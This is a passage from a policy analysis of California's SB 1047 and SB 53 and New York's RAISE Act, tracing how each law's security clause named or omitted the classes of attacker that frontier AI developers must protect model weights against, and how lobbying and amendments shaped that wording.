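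Anthropic also proposed some security language. It thought that ordering a company to delete a dangerous model was too extreme a remedy, and suggested letting the company keep a few copies "stored to a high security standard consistent with best practices". It did not specify which attackers those copies should be safe from, although it was used to listing attackers in its own policies. Apparently it saw no need for such a list in a statute, or at least didn't think of one.

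In a second letter, to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) judged that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It still had concerns about audits, court orders before any harm had occurred, checks on the customers of computing clusters, incident reporting and whistleblowers. As in its first letter, it did not address the attackers named in the bill.

The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, came a little closer to objecting to a duty to stop the world's best hackers. In passages quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Chamber attacked "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible, requirements" backed by harsh penalties. Such a duty could fit that description, but the examples that staff quoted were about other things. The Chamber argued that developers would have to judge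 a model's dangers before training it, that a shutdown requirement would threaten open models, and that developers would be liable for misuse by others.

OpenAI and Meta made broader objections that did not depend on the bill's security clause. OpenAI argued in August that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead of the states, and Meta was worried about how the bill would affect models that anyone can download.

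Committee hearings left little time to argue over a single phrase. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024) shows that each side could bring two witnesses to the 18 June hearing, with two minutes each. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024) records much the same limits on 2 July. With four minutes to attack a bill this long, opponents would naturally start with liability.

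However, opponents could weaken the duty without mentioning the attackers. Anthropic wanted the state to be able to sue before any harm had occurred only if a company had failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, had lied about it, or was creating an imminent catastrophic risk. Under that plan, the state usually could not have sued a developer with weak defences against spies until harm occurred.

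The August amendments kept the reference to advanced persistent threats but removed much of the state's power to punish a developer for ignoring them. In the draft that *A Major Flaw* quotes, the state could seek a civil penalty for any violation from 2026 onwards. In the enrolled bill, a violation of the developer's duties led to a penalty only if it caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft of property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could still ask a court to order better security before any harm occurred.

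Industry pressure helped change when the state could enforce the duty, but there is no sign that it was directed at which attackers the duty covered. This supports lobbying as an explanation for the change in enforcement, but not for why laws leave the attackers unspecified.

Anthropic argued publicly that AI safety is a "nascent field" in which the state might prescribe the wrong practices. It cited its own safety policy as an example, which proved full of ambiguities when the company first applied it to a product. The argument is strong for tests of whether a model could help build a weapon, because nobody had much experience with those, but weaker for keeping intruders out of computers, which banks and armies have been doing for decades. Security starts to look like a research problem too only at the top of RAND's scale, where experts doubted that any system would hold.

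### The guidance that might have set a tier

The February version of the bill would have required developers to "implement all covered guidance", including guidance from NIST and from a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. This requirement was stronger than the bill's definition of an APT. The Division could have required developers to withstand, for example, a hundred-person operation with a $10 million budget, and then revised those figures as attackers improved, without a new law.

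The legislature reduced this power in stages. Wiener told a Senate committee on 23 April that amendments had clarified the meaning of covered guidance and authorised the Division to issue guidance (CalMatters, 2024). By 5 June the definition covered only guidance relevant to managing the safety risks of models that might have hazardous capabilities, but developers still had to implement that guidance.

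In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended the bill so that developers no longer had to follow guidance, only to "consider" it. The amendments also removed a rule that a developer's protocol must meet any further criteria the Division set. Staff explained many of the changes at length, including a new power for the Division to adjust the bill's computing thresholds, but did not explain this one.

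The change came five weeks before Anthropic's July letter, so the letter can't have caused it. Anthropic objected even to the weaker version, complaining that developers must "consider" guidance that nobody had written yet. It also wanted the Division abolished, partly because the Division's staff would have no experience building frontier models. The legislature abolished the Division in August.

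The enrolled bill kept the guidance but made the Government Operations Agency, an existing part of the state government, responsible for issuing it. The agency had to do so by January 2027 and every year after that, and the guidance had to include "more specific components of, or requirements under" the developer's duties. Those duties included the security clause, so the agency could have recommended which tier of attacker developers should withstand. The guidance also had to be consistent with NIST's and approved by a nine-member board, which had one seat for an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

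A recommended tier might have mattered in practice because the agency would also have written binding rules for auditors, who had to check compliance with every duty in the section. A developer that ignored the state's recommended tier would at least have had to explain why to its auditor. Anthropic described the interaction between the guidance, the audit rules and the phrase "reasonable care" as ambiguous enough "to raise concerns", though it did not expect this ambiguity to lead to unnecessary enforcement.

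For computing power, the legislature wrote an exact threshold into the bill and told the agency to update it every year through regulations, so that it would keep up with the technology. It could have done the same for attackers by putting a tier in the statute and having an agency revise it. Concern about obsolescence doesn't explain why it chose binding regulations for computing power and optional guidance for attackers.

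### Can anyone keep a patient adversary out?

The most direct criticism of the phrase came from outside the lobbying campaign. *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors* called the reference to APTs the biggest of the bill's many flaws. It appeared when the bill was already on its way to the governor, too late to affect the text.

The author argued that nobody can keep a patient, dedicated adversary out of a network, because every network depends on software and people, and attackers can exploit both. The author pointed to the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which attackers had broken into heavily fortified networks with patience, ingenuity and perhaps a little money. By this reasoning, a law that makes an AI company responsible for keeping such attackers out requires something no company can do.

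The author added that the bill might make things worse. It required an outside auditor, which is an ideal target for an attacker who wants to reach the developer, because employees will open an attachment from their own auditor. If the attack succeeds, the developer faces penalties, while the vendor of the failed security software is protected by the terms of its contract. The author wanted the federal government to regulate software vendors before anyone regulated AI.

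Commenters replied that this misread the clause, which required a developer to implement appropriate protections but did not make the developer liable for whatever a malicious intruder did. One said labs would be fined "if they don't implement such protections, not if they get compromised". Large companies could also buy insurance or negotiate better contracts.

The commenters were right about the text. SB 1047 required developers to take APTs into account, and the objection would succeed only if the bill had required them to defeat every APT. They were right even about the older draft that the essay quoted, and the addition of "reasonable" made their case stronger.

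The author replied with a better point about hindsight. An investigation would follow a breach, and the author expected it to blame the developer almost every time. Judges and juries find it hard to believe that security was adequate when they know it failed. The August amendments might have made this worse. They tied most penalties to actual harm, including theft of property, so a court would probably first examine a developer's security just after someone had breached it. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a $100 million model, and the penalty for later violations could reach 30 per cent.

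A more precise attacker tier would have helped an honest developer. If the bill had required protections to withstand a ten-person criminal group, a developer robbed by an intelligence service could still have shown that it met the standard. But almost any successful attack on a frontier developer fits the bill's phrase "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". Companies worried about being judged in hindsight therefore had a reason to ask for a narrower definition of the attacker, and it is a little surprising that Anthropic, which reviewed the bill closely, didn't.

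### The veto

The August amendments did not satisfy the bill's critics. In a 19 August letter to the Speaker of the Assembly, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged "additional flexibility and clarity" but still found substantial problems with the bill's underlying design. The legislature passed the bill despite these objections.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to how it chose which models to regulate. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of large systems. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on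 evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom's veto blocked the whole bill, including the duty to consider APTs, but his veto message did not object to the security clause or the attackers it named. This suggests that the clause's wording was not why he refused to sign. It is only limited evidence that he was content with the wording, because a governor explaining a veto doesn't need to list every fault in a bill.

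When Newsom called for adaptability, he was criticising SB 1047 for being built around the size of models. His call is close to the usual argument for technology-neutral drafting, but model size was the most exact part of the bill and had nothing to do with how exactly it described an attacker.

### Ignorance, secrecy and foreign governments

Three months before RAND's levels became public, SB 1047's drafters named a class of attacker by adapting a thirteen-year-old definition. That rules out ignorance and shows that they could do so without a scale made for AI. After RAND published its final report, the legislature amended the bill five more times without adopting the levels, so a missing scale can't be the reason it left them out.

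It is harder to rule out ignorance among the members who voted. The Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, but a legislator could vote for it without noticing that it mentioned APTs. In their summary for the June hearing, staff wrote only that developers must "implement protections to prevent unauthorized access", and the term appears much later, in the full text. Members may have accepted it because nobody had told them what it might cost.

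Secrecy did not stop the legislature from naming attackers either. It took its definition from a public document, so it needed no classified briefing. Under the bill, developers would publish their protocols with redactions to protect public safety and trade secrets, and the attorney general could read the full versions. A legislature can therefore state publicly which attackers developers must withstand and still keep the details of the defences private.

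Classified knowledge would matter more for choosing a precise tier, and a state legislature would have trouble getting it. Anthropic touched on this when it wrote that catastrophic risks relate to national security and might in theory be "best handled at the federal level". It suggested that California could draw on guidance from NIST's AI Safety Institute. Secrecy could therefore help explain why SB 1047 has no tier, but not why another law would not mention skilled attackers at all.

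Reluctance to name foreign states is a similarly limited explanation. Between February and August, the bill's definition of an APT named no country and did not contain the word "government", so an official worried about offending a foreign state would have had nothing to remove. The drafters may even have chosen the term because it avoids naming states. The example is weaker evidence about the European Union, where national governments negotiate the laws and have their own foreign relations to protect, but they could have used the same NIST definition.

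## California's SB 53, which requires disclosure and sets no security standard

After vetoing SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group, which published its final report on 17 June 2025. Three weeks later Scott Wiener, the senator who had written SB 1047, rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to follow the report's recommendations on transparency. SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025.

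Under the enacted text, reprinted in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each company must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. The seventh is its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

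This clause requires the developer to describe how it protects weights it has not released, but it sets no level of protection. The phrase "internal or external parties" prevents a developer from describing its firewalls and ignoring its own staff. However, it distinguishes attackers only by whether they work for the company, so a lone amateur and a foreign intelligence service are both external parties.

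### A clause that arrived in July

When Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, it did little more than state that the legislature intended to create safeguards for frontier models. By spring it had become a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. That version had no security clause. The Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

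| Version | Security clause | How the developer must describe its security | Thefts of weights it must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, as introduced | None | – | – |
| May, as the Senate passed it | None | – | – |
| 8 July | Covers "cybersecurity practices" and how the developer secures unreleased weights | "in specific detail" | All |
| 5 September, and as enacted | Covers cybersecurity practices "to secure unreleased model weights" | How it "approaches" them | Only those that result in death or bodily injury |

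No version of SB 53 named a class of attacker, so no amendment removed one. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to protect their models, and it referred to advanced persistent threats to help define which protections were "appropriate". In SB 53, Wiener replaced that duty with a duty to describe the protections. SB 53 doesn't require the protections to be appropriate, so the reference was no longer needed.

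The September changes weakened the clause. The July version would have required developers to describe "in specific detail" how they secured their weights, which would have been hard to do without saying whom they were securing them against. The September version requires them to describe their approach, which they can do in much more general terms. It also covers only the cybersecurity practices that secure the weights, whereas the July version covered all of a developer's cybersecurity practices. A developer can therefore leave out how it protects its training methods and other know-how, which a rival might want just as much.

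### The stated reason

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, calls the bill a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Staff wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses contrasted this approach with "dictating safety standards".

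Supporters and opponents of the bill both described it as focused on transparency. The Secure AI Project, one of its sponsors, wrote that it required companies to be open about their approach but did not require specific technical standards. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies, who opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it, appreciated its focus on transparency compared with SB 1047. Anthropic, which supported it, welcomed disclosure in place of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". This agreement makes it likely that the stated reason was the real one.

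SB 53 specifies which companies it covers, how much harm counts as catastrophic (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage) and how quickly developers must report an incident (15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk). But it sets no standard for how well developers must secure their models, test them or reduce risks. The security clause is no vaguer than the clauses around it, which suggests that lawmakers were not especially nervous about specifying attackers.

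That counts against secrecy and diplomatic caution as explanations for this law. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also discussed hostile governments, warning that "state sponsored actors" could use AI to attack power grids and other infrastructure, but they did not discuss the same actors as people who might steal the AI.

The working group's report gave the legislature respectable grounds for relying on transparency. Staff quoted a passage that called openness about risks and safeguards "the foundation for understanding how model developers manage risk". The sponsors added that the bill's requirement to disclose cybersecurity policies mirrored the report's recommendations. The industry coalition quoted a different passage, which accepted that companies could publish general details about risks but urged care with "specific details about concrete vulnerabilities".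 Both sides used the report to argue about how much developers should publish, and neither cited it on which attackers developers should plan for.

### Tiers for models but not for attackers

A disclosure law can still ask about attackers. SB 53's drafters did something very similar for the dangerous abilities of models.

At the July hearing, Wiener agreed to amendments that required developers to publish their capability thresholds. These are the points at which a company considers a model dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, for example because it can help a novice make a known biological weapon. The amendments allowed for "multiple tiered thresholds", and the enacted law kept that idea. Each developer, rather than the state, chooses the tiers and publishes them.

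Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave two main reasons. Leading companies already used such thresholds, as the working group had shown by quoting Google's and OpenAI's reports. Publishing the thresholds would also let outside experts test a company's model against them and check the company's claims.

Both reasons apply almost as well to attackers. Anthropic had already published a list of the attackers it planned for, and outside experts can test a company's defences against a simulated criminal gang more usefully if the company has said it means to stop one. The drafters could have added a few words to the security clause requiring each developer to state which classes of attacker its practices were meant to withstand, and SB 53 would still have set no security standard.

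So the disclosure design doesn't explain why SB 53 lets developers leave out which attackers they plan for. The most likely reason is that no one raised the issue with staff. Staff added capability thresholds after the working group's report pointed them out, and nothing in the analyses suggests that anyone did the same for attackers.

When staff compared the two bills, they noted that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, did not require developers to be able to shut a model down. But they summarised SB 1047's security clause as "cybersecurity safeguards" and did not mention that it had named a class of attacker. They would probably have pointed out this difference if they had thought it mattered. Wiener must have known that a bill could name a class of attacker, since his earlier one had. He more likely left the phrase out because it seemed to belong to the approach he had abandoned.

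### A bank and its blueprint

In a July letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups objected to this security clause, arguing that describing cybersecurity in detail would help attackers. They called it "almost akin to a bank putting a blueprint" of its cameras online, along with its guards' procedures and the times it empties the vault. They asked the legislature to allow "a level of generality".

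On 5 September the legislature removed the words "in specific detail". Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then wrote a new analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), for a second hearing on 11 September. It lists simpler disclosure requirements among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", and quotes a new letter in which the Chamber and two other trade groups said they appreciated the change in the level of detail. Together, the request, the matching amendment and the letter of thanks are strong evidence that lobbying influenced the bill.

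The lobbyists obtained a vaguer description of defences. In the passages that staff quoted, they did not object to naming attackers, which the bill had never required developers to do. Their argument wouldn't have worked well against such a requirement. A bank can tell its customers that it built its vault to keep out a professional gang with cutting tools without revealing where its cameras are.

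A stronger objection is that by listing the attackers it plans for, a company also reveals which ones it doesn't. If the list names only criminal groups and insiders, a foreign intelligence service learns that the developer may not be ready for its attacks. But a capable service could probably find that out without the list, and the public has no other easy way to know.

The coalition was more willing to name attackers when it discussed the state's own security. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. In its September letter, the coalition warned that the office would have to protect these summaries from "cybercriminals, foreign adversaries, or bad actors" and called for "ironclad safeguards". The law requires the office to "take all necessary precautions" against unauthorised access. It therefore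 sets a security standard, at least in words, for summaries of risk assessments but not for model weights.

Companies took different sides on the bill. Tran (2025) reports in *Governing Frontier AI* that OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against it alongside the Chamber of Progress, a trade group, warning of duplicated reporting and harm to innovation. Anthropic was the only major developer to support it openly. Anthropic wrote in its letter that the bill would formalise practices it and many competitors already followed. It did not ask for changes to the security clause and had little reason to, because the bill let each company write its own framework, much as Anthropic had proposed in 2024.

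### What else the opponents won

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists thirteen ways the legislature narrowed the bill in response to its opponents. Besides the cut in detail, several of these changes affect security.

The July amendments would have required an independent audit every year from 2030, but this requirement was removed by September. The auditor would have checked whether a developer followed its own protocol, and would have reported any part that was too unclear to check. A promise of "robust security" that did not say which attackers it covered might well have been reported as too unclear.

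The opponents also persuaded the legislature to drop whistleblower protection for contractors. Staff pointed out that this left auditors and red-teamers (specialists who attack a company's systems to find weaknesses) without protection. Auditors and red-teamers are among the outsiders most likely to notice that a company's security is worse than its framework suggests.

The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The new maximum is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company subject to the law's main duties.

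Narrowing the incident reports did more to limit what the state can learn about attackers. The July version of the bill required developers to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights, or any theft of them, to the attorney general within 15 days as a "critical safety incident". The enacted law counts access or theft only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's weights and quietly used the model for its own research, the July version of the bill would have required the developer to tell the state within 15 days of discovering the theft. The law as enacted doesn't require the developer to report the theft unless someone is hurt. The rule requiring a report within 24 hours when lives are at risk doesn't change this, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If the thief later uses the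 model to hurt people, investigators may struggle to connect the injury to the theft.

Staff also attribute this change to the opposition, but it goes further than the complaints they quote. The coalition had objected in July that a developer can't report what happens inside other companies that modify or build on its model. That objection doesn't apply to theft from the developer's own servers, which the developer is best placed to notice.

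The definition in the law's separate chapter on whistleblowers still includes thefts that cause "damage to, or loss of, property". This broader definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects, so it doesn't restore the duty to report those thefts. The mismatch looks like a leftover from drafting.

This narrowing works against the bill's purpose. The working group recommended incident reports to build evidence, and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because he wanted rules with a stronger empirical basis. A legislature would want to know who steals weights and how in order to choose a sensible attacker tier. California's reporting system will miss most of the thefts that could inform that choice, because espionage is among the most likely motives and rarely injures anyone soon.

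### Can disclosure make a developer name its attackers?

Two developers with identical security could both comply with SB 53 even if only one told the public which attackers its security is meant to stop. The first might publish a framework stating that it encrypts its weights, restricts access and monitors its network. The second might add that it designed these controls to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, but not a determined state.

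The second company has also taken on more legal risk. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek penalties from a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" or makes a materially misleading statement about it. If a criminal gang steals the weights, the second company may have to explain why its controls did not work as promised, while the first need only show that it used encryption, access restrictions and monitoring. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the risk is modest, but developers still have an incentive to be vague.

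Some companies name attackers without being required to. Anthropic did so before SB 53 existed, and in August 2026 it also disclosed a class of attacker that its safeguards don't cover, which SB 53 did not require. Its disclosures undermine the claim that such information is too sensitive to release. But Anthropic has a habit of publishing, so its example is weak evidence of what a more secretive company would disclose under the law.

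A developer reluctant to disclose details could also try to redact them. The law lets developers redact whatever is "necessary to protect" their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The Chamber of Progress complained that even these explanations could expose vulnerabilities.

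A developer could and should use this provision to redact the layout of its network. It would find it harder to argue that redacting the words "organised criminals" was necessary. But this question will rarely arise, because a developer that doesn't want to name its attackers can leave them out of the framework.

SB 53 allows a developer to weaken a promise to withstand a particular attacker, but makes doing so awkward. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that had promised to withstand state intelligence services and then decided that this was too expensive would have to explain the change publicly.

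The law may also indirectly encourage developers to name attackers. The first of the ten subjects a developer must address is its approach to incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If naming attackers became standard practice, a developer that declined to do so would at least have to word this description with some care. However, the law requires only a description, and a developer could describe an approach that omits the practice.

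Naming a class of attacker is arguably more useful under SB 53 because the law's disclosures are public. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from September 2025, contrasts the bill with the EU's AI Act, under which companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency. It describes SB 53's disclosures as "more high level" but open to anyone. A reader with no technical training can understand a class of attacker, and naming one gives little away. Details of firewalls and access controls don't suit a public document, because most readers can't judge them and attackers can use them.

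### How much a light-touch law can do

The advocacy group ARI argued in November 2025 that SB 53 was a good first step but would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. It objected that the law neither verifies companies' promises nor sets a minimum standard for them. ARI said a large developer could announce that it did "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it thought them unimportant.

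The staff's own summary, that developers must explain "whether and how" they manage risks, supports ARI's reading, even though that reading sounds exaggerated. A court might still hold that a company with no security practices had failed to describe any. How a court would rule hardly matters for security, because no frontier developer would admit to having no defences, and a paragraph about encryption and access controls is enough to comply. The legislature acknowledged the gap in the bill's findings, which state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the law's rules on frameworks do not require them to take it.

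Supporters have a reasonable case for starting with disclosure. Companies know far more about their models than the state does, and a legislature that sets standards too early may choose bad ones. SB 53 also makes voluntary promises enforceable. Anthropic argued that without such a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The lighter approach won over some opponents of SB 1047. Tran lists the investor Martin Casado, the Harvard researcher Ben Brooks and the former White House adviser Dean Ball among those who praised SB 53 as more balanced and technically realistic.

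Transparency is also supposed to improve companies' behaviour. The working group expected that if companies disclosed their safety measures and outsiders verified them, those with weaker measures would stand out and feel pressure to catch up. SB 53 requires the disclosure but not the verification. ARI notes that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and quotes the working group's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient".

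Readers of these disclosures also can't compare two companies that both claim strong protection unless they know which attackers each one plans for. A developer that spends heavily to resist state intelligence services gets little credit if a competitor that plans only for criminals can publish a similar paragraph. Naming the attackers would make the comparison possible and would barely weaken the company's security, which is the best argument that SB 53 should have required it.

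Nobody in the debate seems to have made that argument. ARI wanted a federal agency with the power to set standards, including minimum safety measures, but did not ask for those standards to specify an attacker. Even Newsom, who signed the bill, said that it "does a little, not enough". ARI's example of a stronger law was New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature had passed in June 2025. That act required reasonable cybersecurity protections as well as a published account of them.

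## New York's RAISE Act before and after the governor's amendments

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has had two very different texts. The legislature passed the first, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. That version named a class of attacker, though only vaguely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace it. They did so in March 2026 with a chapter amendment, New York's term for a follow-up bill that changes a law on terms settled with the governor. Most of the new text comes from California's SB 53, and it no longer names a class of attacker.

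The June text covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Before deploying such a model, a company had to write, implement and publish a "safety and security protocol". The bill as passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required this protocol to describe, among other things, "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of unauthorised access or misuse leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage.

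### A security standard inside a definition

Like SB 53, the June text required developers to "describe" their security, but it also required the protections they described to be reasonable and to reduce the risk if they worked. A developer might have published a protocol with passwords, locked doors and encryption that would stop a lone amateur but not a professional group with several months to spend. The attorney general could have argued that this document did not meet the definition of a protocol, so the developer had no valid one. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

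New York's legislature had therefore written a disclosure duty that mentioned attackers. That weakens the explanation that SB 53 leaves out attackers because it is a disclosure law.

However, the phrase "sophisticated actors" would not have settled much in court. The bill did not define it, so it could mean a criminal gang or an intelligence service. A developer had only to reduce the risk "appropriately". The phrase also applied to misuse, so it covered a customer clever enough to trick a model into helping with a weapon as well as a thief. And the access had to be of a kind that could lead to critical harm, which might exclude a rival that stole a model only to save on training costs.

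The RAISE Act's drafters probably worked from California's SB 1047, since both bills contain the phrase "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections". SB 1047 also referred to "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". New York kept "sophisticated actors" but dropped "advanced persistent threats", the part of the phrase that had a definition.

PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking service, lists three Senate versions, dated 27 March, 3 June and 9 June. The attacker phrase is already in the March version, also published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and the only change to the security clause by June was that "frontier model" became "frontier models". Elsewhere in the bill, the legislature removed three provisions before passage. These had required a yearly outside audit, protected whistleblowers, and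 required a protocol to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. According to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, Bores explained the whistleblower cut by saying that existing labour law already covered most of what that section did.

Those cuts suggest that opponents or cautious colleagues were getting changes made before the vote. The sponsors could have removed the attacker phrase in either of two rounds of amendments if anyone had asked.

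### What the amendment replaced

Bores introduced the chapter amendment, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), on 6 January 2026. It replaces the entire earlier article with a new one that does not contain the words "sophisticated actors". Hochul signed the Senate's companion bill on 27 March, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. The summary of the enacted law in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* has the same security clause as the Assembly bill.

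| Provision | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Describe "reasonable" protections that "appropriately reduce" the risk | Describe "in detail" how the developer handles practices to secure unreleased weights |
| Attackers | "sophisticated actors" | "internal or external parties" |
| Thefts of weights to report | Those that give demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm | Those that result in death or bodily injury |
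| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Dangerous models | No deployment if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Companies covered | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | Over $500 million in annual revenue |

The new text shows clear signs of copying from California's law. Its opening findings list the benefits AI might bring to New Yorkers, with "wildfire forecasting and prevention" second, after medicine. California's law has the same list, and wildfires are a more obvious priority there.

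New York also copied the gap in California's reporting rule. Under the June text, a developer would very likely have had to report the theft of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, even if nobody had been hurt yet.

The June text was due to take effect ninety days after it became law. Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, so its effective date was 19 March 2026, eight days before she signed the amendment. For about a week, therefore, New York apparently had a law in force that named sophisticated attackers. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

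### The governor's rewrite

In *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, Lapowsky reported in December 2025 that Governor Hochul had proposed replacing the entire bill with SB 53, with minimal changes. Two people who had read her markup described it to Lapowsky, and one said the message to legislators was "Take it or leave it."

The sponsors still negotiated, and City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes what they won back. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office will oversee the law. Developers must also describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, while California requires them to describe only how they "approach" it. The sponsors thus reversed part of the concession on detail that business groups had won in California.

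The sponsors were therefore negotiating individual words in the sentence that governs the security clause. They could have asked to add three more, "including sophisticated actors", after "internal or external parties". The phrase would have fitted into California's wording without any other change. Nothing in either account suggests that they asked for it. City & State reports two defeats for the sponsors, the loss of the ban on releasing unsafe models and the loss of the threshold based on training costs.

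Lapowsky's sources had even more reason to mention the phrase, because they disliked the rewrite. They described its weaknesses at length, including the omission of small models trained on the output of larger ones, but the article's list of differences does not mention attackers. Lapowsky may have cut a detail that seemed minor, but the phrase does not seem to have mattered much to the people who wanted the stronger bill.

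Hochul explained the rewrite in her approval message, writing that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025). She was describing the bill as a whole, and the "standardized criteria" she welcomed are the subjects a developer's published framework must cover. Her criticism would also be fair if applied to "sophisticated actors", since nobody could say who they were. A definition would have fixed that, but the amended text is less specific about attackers than the original.

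The governor complained that the bill was too general. This counts against technology-neutral drafting as an explanation, because she would be unlikely to object to general wording if she wanted it to help the law last.

### What the opponents asked for

The trade associations asked for a veto and gave their reasons within a week of the bill's passage. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) objected that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models, and warned that this would drive open models out of the state. It also complained that the bill would remove legal protections developers use to manage this risk. The March version had voided contract terms that shifted liability to customers, but the version that passed had no such provision, so CCIA may have been arguing against an old draft. CCIA did not mention the security clause, and this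 omission is still informative because the old draft also mentioned attackers.

NetChoice, another technology trade association, sent its own letter on 17 June. The letter, *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025), warned of a patchwork of state rules and of liability falling on developers. NetChoice's press release, *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act*, lists five objections. One comes fairly close to the question of attackers, namely that the bill would punish developers "instead of malicious actors and criminals for the abuse of AI tools".

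NetChoice applied that principle to people who misuse a model, not to those who steal one. One could extend it to theft and argue that the state should pursue the spy and leave the company alone. NetChoice's general complaint about "vague standards and onerous penalties" could also apply to the phrase "sophisticated actors", but NetChoice did not make that connection.

Eight organisations, including NetChoice and CCIA, also signed a joint letter urging the state to encourage industry best practices, support safety research and enforce its existing laws. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* reprints the letter.

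Lapowsky reports that the American Innovators Network, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025. In the week of the leaked rewrite, Leading the Future, a political fund with money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, released an advertisement attacking Bores, who was running for Congress. One of Lapowsky's sources, who was on the losing side, guessed from a "gut reaction" that the fund had scared the governor. Bores had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign, and her spokesperson said that donations have no effect on her decisions.

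The local industry's position makes it less clear that lobbyists dictated the text. Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies in the city, opposed the bill in June and said it was among several that would "squander our state's position as a leader in AI" (Tech:NYC, 2025). But Lapowsky's sources said that in negotiations the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, and that the governor's proposal went further than the group was asking. When Hochul signed the bill, Tech:NYC praised its alignment with California for "reducing patchwork policy".

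Uniformity was the one request that nearly everyone made, and Hochul largely granted it. Gounardes complained to City & State that technology and venture capital firms were "trying to literally write their own AI safety laws for us". There is therefore strong evidence that industry wanted a weaker law, or one like California's, but none that anybody wanted the attacker phrase removed. The phrase was dropped because Hochul replaced the whole article that contained it.

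### Pressure from Washington

The federal government was also trying to stop states from regulating AI. WRVO's *NY lawmakers want to avoid 'critical harm' by AI* (2025) reported that members of Congress were already threatening to override such laws when the bill passed in June. In December President Trump signed an executive order that "seeks to strip states of existing AI regulations", according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul signs more bills into law as year ends* (2025). Opponents soon challenged it in court.

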